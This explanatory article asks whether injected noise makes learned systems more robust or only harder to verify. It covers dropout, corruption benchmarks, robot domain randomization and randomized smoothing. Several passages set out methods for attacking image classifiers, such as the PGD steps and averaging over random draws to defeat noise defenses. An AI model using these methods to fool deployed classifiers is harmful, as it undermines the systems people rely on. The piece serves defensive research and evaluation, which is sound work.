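# Does Injected Noise Make Learned Systems More Robust, or Only Harder to Verify?

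## What is injected noise, and what would count as a gain or a cost?

Injected noise is randomness that a designer deliberately adds to a learned system, which is a program fitted to examples instead of built from hand-written rules. The noise can go into the data the system receives, its internal numbers or its answers. Engineers have added noise during training for decades, mainly to stop systems from memorizing their examples. Around 2017, researchers began to propose noise as a defense against people trying to fool the system. They still disagree about how well this defense works, and random behavior usually makes a system harder to check.

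### Where the noise goes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, so an image classifier for CIFAR-10 receives a list x of 3,072 numbers. It computes a function f_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The computation runs in layers. Each layer uses its weights to combine the numbers from the previous layer into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer outputs ten scores, one per class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the scores shift toward classes other than the correct label y.

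A designer can add noise to the input x, the weights θ, the activations or the output scores. *Parametric Noise Injection* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) uses one formula for the first three. It replaces each number v with v + α·η, where η is a fresh draw from a bell curve centered on zero. The bell curve has the same spread as the numbers it disturbs, so the starting value α = 0.25 makes the noise a quarter as large as the normal variation in that layer. Training then adjusts α. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021), the defender computes the scores F(x) and adds a bell-curve draw before releasing them. The border between activations and output is a convention, since noise in the last layer is the same as noise on the output. For this reason, *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) leaves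 out the last layer when comparing noise in different layers.

Injected noise can also be a random change to an input's size and position, rather than a random number added to a value. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged pictures 299 pixels wide to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed each at a random position in a black frame 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible versions of every picture, and the network classifies one picked at random.

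### When the noise acts

Timing matters more than place for most of what follows, because it decides whether the finished system is random at all.

Some designers use noise only in training. For example, in *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage, which caused tiny arithmetic errors at every step. They then ran the finished classifiers at normal voltage. Such a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, and any effect of the noise is already in its weights.

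Others add noise at run time and take a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f gives most often when bell-curve noise disturbs the picture:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability that f(x + noise) = c.

Mathematically, g is not random, since it assigns one class to each picture. But nobody can exactly compute the probabilities that determine this class for a neural network, so in practice an engineer runs f on, say, a hundred noisy copies of the picture and counts how often f returns each class. Repeating this may change the most common class if the top counts are close, but not if one class is far ahead.

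The remaining option is to run the network once, with fresh noise, and return the output. Xie and colleagues' resizing works this way, as does the defense in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), which adds new noise to each submitted picture. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (2023), describe such a system as a probabilistic classifier, which maps a picture to a probability for each label and then draws one label at random with those probabilities. If "cat" has probability 0.9, the same photograph gets a different label one time in ten on average.

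Software noise usually comes from a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The same seed gives the same noise, so resetting the seed before every picture makes a single-draw system deterministic. Seeds can also reproduce a whole training run, according to the review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), provided that everything else stays the same, which it often does not. Incidental nondeterminism is unintended variation between runs, such as rounding differences on graphics processors. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) points out that engineers cannot seed it, only switch it on or off. The undervolted processor's errors are also of the incidental kind, and no seed can replay them, but they count as injected noise because someone introduced them deliberately.

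### What the noise should protect against

Noise might help with inputs that are merely unfamiliar, or with inputs that someone has designed to cause an error. These are different problems.

The first is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system trained on and those it receives in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten realistic cases, including tumor detectors used at a new hospital and animal recognizers used with new camera traps. In another case, a classifier identifying land use in satellite images was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. They also warn that robustness to one shift does not necessarily carry over to another. A model can handle artificially blurred or speckled pictures well and still fail on photographs from a different source, which is a reason for caution about any noise method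 tested only on more noise.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the system gets it wrong. The limit on the size of the change δ is called the perturbation budget, ε. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary straight-line distance. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which allows every value in a 3,072-value picture to move by 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Moving all of them that far gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps, or a thousand pixels by 8. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge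 that real attackers do not keep to such limits, but defend using them because a system that fails against tiny measured changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and see outputs. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender should assume the method is public, as cryptographers do, and may keep secret only something that is easy to replace and impossible to extract. Fresh noise at run time meets both conditions, but a random vector that the defender picks once and adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected scores from the observed ones. So the usual white-box attacker on a randomized system knows everything about it except the next random draw.

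The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made popular. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the picture to increase the loss.

1. Start at the original picture x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each of the 3,072 values, it shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
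3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2, using the changed picture.

Each round replaces the current picture xᵗ with Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π pulls the result back within the budget. A single round with a step as large as the whole budget gives the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

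Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a given attack. It can only overstate true robustness, because a better attack may succeed where the one tested failed. Rakin and colleagues trained a 20-layer network with adjustable noise in the ordinary way, which drove the noise almost to zero. The network classified 92.11% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but 0.00% after seven rounds of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks through adversarial training, in which the network trains on PGD-altered pictures with their correct labels.

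Noise interferes with these attacks. PGD needs a gradient, and if the network changes with every draw, so does the gradient. A black-box attacker often estimates the gradient by submitting two nearly identical pictures and comparing their scores, and a little noise can swamp the small difference between the scores. This makes it important to consider adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defense. The obvious way to adapt to noise is to average over many draws. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) shows that noise on the scores, too weak to affect accuracy, held off black-box attacks, but a white-box attacker got past it by averaging over a small number of samples.

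A random system can also be scored in more than one way. Suppose a classifier labels an altered picture correctly with probability 0.99. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the average, which gives a score of 0.99 on that picture. If the attacker can submit the picture a hundred times and needs only one error, the probability that the classifier makes no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Which figure is relevant depends on whether a single mistake is enough to cause the damage, as it would be with a malware filter.

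### What it means to verify a system

People use "verify" for at least three activities, and noise affects each of them differently.

The least demanding kind of verification is repeating a result, with someone else running the same system on the same input and getting the same output. Reusing the random seed helps a lot with this, at least for injected noise.

Testing can also measure a system's failure rate. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a decent estimate of average behavior, but rare failures are much harder to catch. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. This problem exists without injected noise, but a single-draw system makes it worse, because one correct answer no longer shows that the system will answer correctly when given the same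 input again.

The most demanding kind of verification is proving a property for all inputs in a set. For the image classifier, the property would typically be that no picture within the budget gets a different label. There are too many pictures to test individually. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each value can take 17 levels, which makes 17³⁰⁷² pictures around a single photograph, a number with 3,780 digits. Formal verification instead uses mathematics or exhaustive but cleverly organized computation. Exact methods determine whether a label-changing picture exists, while conservative methods either certify that none exists or are inconclusive. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. A single-draw classifier can give the same picture different labels, so the property has to change. The proof must either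 cover every value the noise can take or establish a probability.

Noise and proof can be compatible. The US standards agency NIST (2025) names three classes of defense that have held up against evasion attacks: adversarial training, formal verification and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from injected noise.

### Two views of the same defenses

Injected noise counts as a gain if the noisy system does better than the same system without noise, either under an attack that takes the noise into account or on a shift that nobody built into the training. Ideally, it should also do better than a deterministic system that uses similar computation. The costs are lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, extra computation, and any added difficulty in repeating results, testing the system and proving its properties. Gains and costs tend to occur together. In the experiments of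 *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), noise of strength 0.01 caused almost no loss of clean accuracy but added no robustness, while noise of strength 0.07 added some robustness but reduced accuracy.

The researchers who proposed early defenses were optimistic about this balance. Xie and colleagues wrote that "randomization at inference time makes the network much more robust to adversarial images." They reasoned that a many-step attack fits its changes so closely to one network and one framing of the picture that a random resize tends to destroy them, and that the attacker cannot know which of the 12,528 versions of the picture will come up. The loss of accuracy seemed small. Without retraining, the randomized networks still correctly classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of the pictures that the plain networks had all classified correctly. But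 the attacks they tested targeted the plain network, one fixed version of the picture, or a chosen group of versions. Xie and colleagues considered it computationally impossible to attack all versions at once, and much of the later debate is about whether an attacker needs to.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, quote that same paper and disagree with it. They advise that "white-box defenses should eschew randomness when possible." They argue that fresh noise gives a patient attacker a new chance with every attempt. It also makes defenses harder to test, because evaluators lose black-box attacks as a diagnostic tool and have to build a special attack for each kind of noise. They also made deterministic versions of three published defenses, which kept most or all of the measured robustness. This suggests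 that the robustness came from something other than unpredictability.

The two camps are closer than they sound in the quotations. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries, and that smoothing needs it for its proof. If the seed is fixed and the attacker learns it, the certificate is no longer justified. Omidi and colleagues still hold the optimistic view, calling randomization a flexible way to gain robustness with few resources, although they list its known limits in the same passage. The noise they add themselves is no longer present when the classifier is used.

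## Does noise during training help a system cope with unfamiliar inputs?

Noise during training generally makes a system less sensitive to small changes in its input. Whether that helps depends on the inputs it later receives. Even in a model with a single weight, the noise helps in some cases and hurts in others.

### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Let the model be f(x) = wx, and let the correct answer always be x itself, so that the true weight is 1. The inputs average zero, their squares average 1, and the loss is the squared error. Now add a fresh random number ξ, with mean zero and variance σ², to the input each time the model trains on it. The average loss becomes

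E[(w(x + ξ) − x)²] = (w − 1)² + σ²w²,

where E stands for the average over inputs and noise. The product of x and ξ drops out because ξ is independent of x and averages zero. What remains is the loss without noise, (w − 1)², plus a penalty σ²w² on the slope of the function, or how strongly the output responds to the input. The best compromise is w = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.8 for σ = 0.5.

This model returns only four fifths of the right answer on clean inputs, so its clean loss is 0.04, compared with 0 for a model trained without noise. On inputs with the training noise, the loss falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The results vary for errors unlike that noise. If a faulty sensor adds 0.5 to every reading, the loss again falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But if the sensor halves every reading, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36, because the model shrinks a signal that the sensor has already shrunk.

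In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) extended the penalty to curved functions such as neural networks, provided the noise is small. The argument for one input and one output goes as follows.

1. Approximate the function near x by its slope and curvature: f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x).
2. Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Since ξ averages zero and ξ² averages σ², the noise adds σ²·E[f′(x)² + (f(x) − y)·f″(x)] to the loss.
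3. The curvature part can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty. But at the best solution f(x) is almost exactly the average correct answer for x, so the errors f(x) − y cancel out and this part nearly vanishes.

That leaves σ²·E[f′(x)²], a penalty on squared slopes. With many inputs and outputs, it becomes the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input. Regularization is anything that restrains a model from fitting its examples too closely, and Tikhonov regularization does so by penalizing derivatives. On this account, noise is a convenient way to apply a deterministic penalty, and Bishop also noted that an engineer could minimize the penalized loss directly without adding noise.

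The equivalence requires small noise, plenty of data and a flexible model. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) shows mathematically that when noise almost completely obscures the picture, a wide network of any depth classifies essentially by comparing the input with the average picture of each class. Most of the experiments below fall between the conditions these two theories assume.

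### Dropout

Dropout applies noise to the activations. At each training step it sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. For an activation a, the division keeps the mean at a, and the noise has variance a²p/(1 − p). In the one-weight model, dropping the input with probability 0.2 adds 0.25w² to the loss, just as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 did, and the best weight is again 0.8.

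The result changes in a real layer, where many activations carry overlapping information. Suppose ten copies of x share the weight equally and drop out independently. The added loss shrinks to 0.025w², and the best total weight rises to about 0.98. So dropout mainly penalizes dependence on any single activation, and it adds little loss when the network can spread its reliance across several.

Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. The network then uses every activation at its normal scale and produces the same output each time for a given input. Some engineers use a method called Monte Carlo dropout, in which they leave dropout on and average the outputs of several runs. This makes the finished system random again.

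### Damaged photographs

Two standard tests, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, measure how well classifiers handle damaged pictures. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the "C" stands for corruptions. The tests apply about 15 kinds of damage, each at five severities, to ordinary test pictures. The damage falls into four categories: random noise, blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as pixelation. Because noise is one of the categories, a network that trained on noise has an unfair advantage on the overall score, so its results in the other categories are better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar damage.

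Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a geometric reason to expect wider benefits from training with noise. A linear classifier's errors lie beyond a flat boundary. If noise of strength σ carries a picture across that boundary with probability μ, the boundary is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the picture, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 from the original, because the noise changes all 3,072 values at once. So a network that fails on only one noisy copy in a hundred may have an adversarial example more than twenty times closer to the original than those copies are.

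Neural networks are not linear, but when Ford and colleagues measured the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest adversarial example for several networks, most pictures fell close to the linear prediction. Reducing errors in noise should therefore push adversarial examples further away, and training on noise did so moderately. Its effect on corruptions was mixed. A CIFAR-10 network trained on noise of random strength up to σ = 0.1 averaged 81.2% accuracy on the corrupted pictures, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. With noise up to 0.4, the average fell to 74.7%.

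The strength of the noise matters. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier researchers had got disappointing results because they tuned it badly. They took ResNet50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the pictures in each batch. The best results came from noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, or from 42.3% to 47.1% when the test's noise categories were excluded. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 75.9%.

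Noise training improved accuracy on distortions the network had not trained on, which is good evidence of transfer. For example, accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on pictures seen through simulated frosted glass and from 45% to 55% on pixelated ones. Noise training gave much less protection against attackers than adversarial training did. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, Rusak and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 18.1% without noise training, 28.1% with it and 58.5% after adversarial training.

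### Why fog is different

Average scores can hide large losses. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 and one trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of random image edits. They removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast edits because the test also includes them.

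| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Pixelation | 73% | 90% | 71% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Reduced contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average over corruptions | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Noise training raised average accuracy by six points but nearly tripled the error rate on fog. The average gain is much smaller when the error on each corruption is divided by the ordinary network's error before averaging. On this measure, the noise-trained network has 98% of the ordinary network's error, and AutoAugment has 64%. This measure gives more weight to the losses from noise training because they fall on corruptions that the ordinary network handled well.

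Yin and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of frequencies. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad changes of brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, while random noise spreads its energy evenly, so noise swamps the fine detail first. A network trained on noise therefore comes to depend more on the low frequencies. This helps when the damage is to fine detail, as with noise and many kinds of blur, but it makes the network more vulnerable to fog and low contrast, which alter the low frequencies.

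One test added disturbances of equal size at different frequencies. The noise-trained network was far better at high frequencies, but when the disturbance was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. Similarly, the one-weight model performed worse when the sensor halved its readings, though that example doesn't involve frequencies.

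When Yin and colleagues trained with noise that had the same mix of frequencies as fog, accuracy on the heaviest real fog dropped from 74% to 46%, so the frequency account is incomplete. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail without losing much, but cannot ignore the low frequencies because they contain most of the picture.

Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, found that noise training did hardly any harm. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44% on fog and stayed at 39% on reduced contrast. The test files may explain part of the disagreement. Rusak and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C images, which are JPEG files, and compression alters them in ways that people barely notice. When Ford and colleagues reduced the contrast themselves, noise training lowered accuracy from 45% to 39%, but on the published files, the networks trained with and without noise both scored about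 36%.

The compression also showed how narrow a gain from noise training can be. When Ford and colleagues added the heaviest bell-curve noise directly to pictures, one noise-trained network classified 57% of them correctly. It classified only 10% correctly on the published versions, which had the same noise plus JPEG compression.

### Newer training methods and larger models

Some recent results are more favorable. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) trained networks with one pass through noisy pictures after every five passes through clean ones. They scaled the noisy updates to keep them from overwhelming the clean ones. With this schedule, bell-curve noise reduced the clean ImageNet error of a vision transformer, a newer type of network, from 20.1% to 19.5%. ResNet50 gained more from "salt-and-pepper" noise,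 which turns random pixels black or white.

They also tested on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. These differ from ordinary photographs in more than noise, so they are a fairer test of unfamiliar inputs. The transformer's error fell slightly, from 55.9% to 53.8%. AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of a picture, brought the error down to 48.6%, and adding Gaussian noise to AugMix did not change that figure. Variety in the training pictures apparently mattered more than noise itself.

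Large models get much of their variety from their training data. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are fairly robust to many corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets already contain them. The models are less robust to noise, blur and snow. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, declines visibly once Gaussian noise reaches the third of five severity levels. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of everyday edits, such as compression and brightness changes. They judged the models generally non-robust, although further training could make them more robust without making them less useful.

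A small amount of noise during training can be enough when the test inputs are corrupted in similar ways. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), corrupting 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures sharply reduced the loss on corrupted test pictures, and corrupting more than 10% brought little further gain. But the experiment used the same three kinds of corruption for training and testing, so it offers little evidence about unfamiliar kinds, such as fog.

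### Randomized simulators for robots

Robotics has made the most practical use of training noise. Practice on a real robot is slow and expensive, so engineers use a simulator to train its policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements. The simulator differs from the real world in many details. In domain randomization, engineers vary those details during training, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation.

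*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes an early success, an object detector trained entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter.

Engineers now randomize the physics as well. *SwingBot* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to swing from bars while varying the mass of the robot's base by up to 15% either way, the friction of the hook and bar between 0.4 and 2.2, and the delay before an action took effect between zero and five time steps. The engineers normally switched these disturbances off for evaluation and use.

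*VIRAL* (2025) trained a humanoid in simulation with random lighting, materials, camera settings and sensor delays. Without further training on hardware, the real robot walked between tables, picking up and placing objects, for up to 54 cycles in a row. The engineers also matched the simulated hands and cameras to the real ones, so randomization was not the only cause of this success. Experiments that remove only the randomization isolate its effect better. For a humanoid that opens doors, *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports success rates in unfamiliar scenes of 5–20% without visual randomization, 66–70% with random plain colors and lighting, and 81–86% with a full range of realistic materials.

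What to randomize depends on the task. In the simulated walking tests of *VLK* (2026), random lighting alone raised success from 41% to 87%, while random camera positions alone raised it only to 48%. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that camera position and table height mattered most. *HERO* (2026) traced rapid shaking in a humanoid's hands to training without random variation in the mass at the end of the arm. Designers have to predict which differences the system will meet, and they may gain little if they overlook the relevant one.

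Wider randomization ranges are not always better. *AffordSim* (2026) varied object positions in training and then had a real robot put a banana on a plate. The best policy succeeded in 10% of trials with no variation, 50% with a 20-centimeter range and 40% with a 30-centimeter range. Each setting had only ten trials, so the last two results differ by one trial, and the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations. Still, the plateau fits a common complaint. *FADA* (2026) describes randomization as standard for humanoids but warns that broad ranges often produce overly conservative policies, which work acceptably across many possible robots but are not well suited to the actual one.

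Some gaps between simulation and reality need a better simulator. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works, He and Xu (2026) describe a four-legged robot for which randomizing the simulated physics was not enough until engineers improved the model of its motors. For cloth and rope, they conclude that randomizing harder does the least to close the gap. Much of domain randomization consists of making expected inputs familiar in advance, so its successes are weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar inputs than they first appear.

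### Hardware faults as training noise

Engineers who train with hardware noise usually do so because the finished network will run on noisy hardware. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that prepared networks for analog chips, which store weights imprecisely, by simulating the target chip's errors during training. Omidi and colleagues did not need to prepare their classifiers for noisy hardware, since they used an undervolted processor only for training. The finished classifiers are deterministic, so engineers can test them or try to prove properties of them as they would for any ordinary network.

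Lowering the voltage during training adds noise while saving power. Omidi and colleagues cut power use by 34–39% by lowering the voltage from 1.031 to between 0.806 and 0.837 volts. To see what errors this caused, they repeated a multiplication a billion times and compared the results bit by bit. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of the number that stores fine precision, not the part that sets its scale. They then trained three kinds of network at both voltages, with matching seeds and starting weights, and attacked all of them with 100 rounds of PGD. The undervolted versions kept higher accuracy, with or without adversarial training, although the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three.

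The explanation is less certain than the measurements. Omidi and colleagues propose that the faults act as regularization, similar to dropout, but the faults were so small that running an already trained network at low voltage hardly changed its accuracy. They don't report repeating the training with other random seeds, so ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the difference. They conclude that the method improves resilience to "both natural and adversarial input variations", but the only altered inputs they tested were adversarial.

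## How does randomized smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

The gains from training with noise are measured in tests, and a stronger attack or a new kind of damage can shrink them. Randomized smoothing provides a proof instead. The smoothed classifier returns the class that its base classifier f gives most often to noisy copies of a picture. If that class wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the picture below a certain size, called the certified radius, can alter the result, whatever the attack. The proof uses only f's votes on the noisy copies, so it doesn't depend on the details of f's weights or layers.

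### An idea from data privacy

The method grew out of differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. It adds randomness to the calculation, so that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. Formally, a random calculation A is differentially private if, for any databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of outputs,

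P(A(d) is in S) ≤ K·P(A(d′) is in S) + τ,

where K is a little above 1 and τ is close to 0.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) treats a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. An attacker who alters the picture slightly can then change each class's average score only by a limited amount. Suppose K = 1.5 and τ = 0 for changes up to some size. At worst, the attacker divides the top class's score by 1.5 and multiplies the runner-up's by 1.5. Scores of 0.70 and 0.30 become 0.47 and 0.45, so the top class still wins. In general, when τ = 0, the prediction is safe if the top score is more than K² times the second.

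The noise can be added at a later stage of the computation instead of to the picture itself, because anything computed from a private output is also private. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added it inside a small separate network, trained to reproduce its input, which they placed in front of a ready-made classifier. This was the first certified defense to work at that scale. The system was provably correct on 60% of test pictures for ℓ2 changes up to 0.1, and it lost 8.5 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

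These guarantees were valid but much weaker than necessary. If f returns the same class for 99% of noisy copies, the privacy formula for bell-curve noise gives a radius of about 0.55σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula that Cohen and colleagues proved a year later gives 2.33σ.

### The worst possible classifier

Suppose the classifier f returns "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of a picture x, with p above one half. If an attacker changes the picture to x + δ, f stays the same, but the noisy copies it classifies are now scattered around x + δ. The guarantee depends on how far this can lower the share of "cat" answers.

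The argument is easiest to follow with noise that has sharp edges, which *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses as a warm-up example. Let the input be a single number, x = 0, and let the noise be equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If an attacker moves the input to 0.4, the noisy copies range from −0.6 to 1.4. Suppose that f returned "cat" for 90% of the original copies. In the worst case, f returns "cat" everywhere between −1 and −0.6, which the new copies cannot reach, and never between 1 and 1.4. Since 20% of the original copies fell between −1 and −0.6, the "cat" share drops to 70%. Even in the worst case, the share stays above one half for any shift smaller than 0.8.

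Bell-curve noise has no edges, but the same search for the worst classifier works.

1. At each point z, compare how densely the original copies and the shifted copies fall. The worst classifier uses up its "cat" answers where the original copies are densest relative to the shifted ones, since those answers count for least after the shift. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement leaves a smaller "cat" share.
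2. For bell-curve noise, the logarithm of the density ratio is (‖δ‖² − 2δ·(z − x))/(2σ²), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. The only thing about z that matters is t, its distance from x measured along the direction of δ. The ratio falls steadily as t grows.
3. The worst classifier therefore returns "cat" wherever t is below some cutoff c, and another class everywhere else. Its "cat" region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change.
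4. The cutoff must give "cat" a share p of the original copies. Along any one direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ, so Φ(c/σ) = p, where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a. Hence c = σΦ⁻¹(p).
5. The shifted copies center on t = ‖δ‖, so their "cat" share is Φ((c − ‖δ‖)/σ). This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below c.

The certified radius is therefore

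R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

which is the distance from the picture to the worst classifier's boundary. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate how close an ordinary network's errors lie, on the assumption that its boundary is flat. For a smoothed classifier the formula is a guarantee, since a flat boundary is the worst case and any other shape is at least as safe.

With more than two classes, the radius can be larger. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the radius is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For example, if "cat" gets 70% of the votes and no other class gets more than 10%, the radius is 0.90σ. The two-class formula gives only 0.52σ, because it counts the other 30% as votes for a single class. Most implementations use the two-class formula anyway, because it requires estimating only one probability.

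Cohen and colleagues also proved that the result is tight. For any change larger than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares but a smoothed prediction that flips under that change. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than its vote shares.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size and design, or even a program that behaves randomly. Smoothing therefore avoids the size limits on exact verification methods, which have to analyze the network's internals. The proof relies instead on the noise, which limits how much a small shift can change the votes. With σ = 0.5, an attacker who shifts the picture by 0.1 units barely changes which noisy copies are likely to come up. If "cat" had 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 86%, whatever the classifier. A shift of 1 unit, or 2σ, changes the copies much more, and the "cat" share could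 fall as low as 24%.

### From votes to a certificate

In practice, the engineer has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for making a prediction and another, which takes more computation, for certifying it.

A hundred noisy copies are usually enough for a prediction. The engineer counts the copies assigned to each of the two most common classes and calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is above a chosen error level α, the procedure abstains. With α = 0.001, 100 copies must split at least 67 to 33 for the procedure to make a prediction. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The procedure was right for 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%, and using 10,000 copies cut the abstentions to 1%.

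Certification needs a reliable lower bound on p, and works as follows.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, say "cat".
2. Draw fresh noise, run f on 100,000 new copies and count the "cat" answers.
3. Calculate the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p. This is the value of p at which a count at least this high would occur with probability α. If p were any smaller, the observed count would be an even rarer piece of luck.
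4. If the bound is above one half, return "cat" with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the winning class may have won the first step partly by luck, and reusing those votes would inflate the estimate. The final certificate is wrong with probability at most α. That probability depends on the engineer's random draws, so a cleverer attack cannot increase it.

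If σ = 0.5 and the classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the lower bound on p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, the certified radius is about 1.16.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f returns "cat" for every one of n copies, the bound on p is only α^(1/n), because a classifier with that value of p would produce a perfect score with probability α. For α = 0.001, the limits are:

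| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

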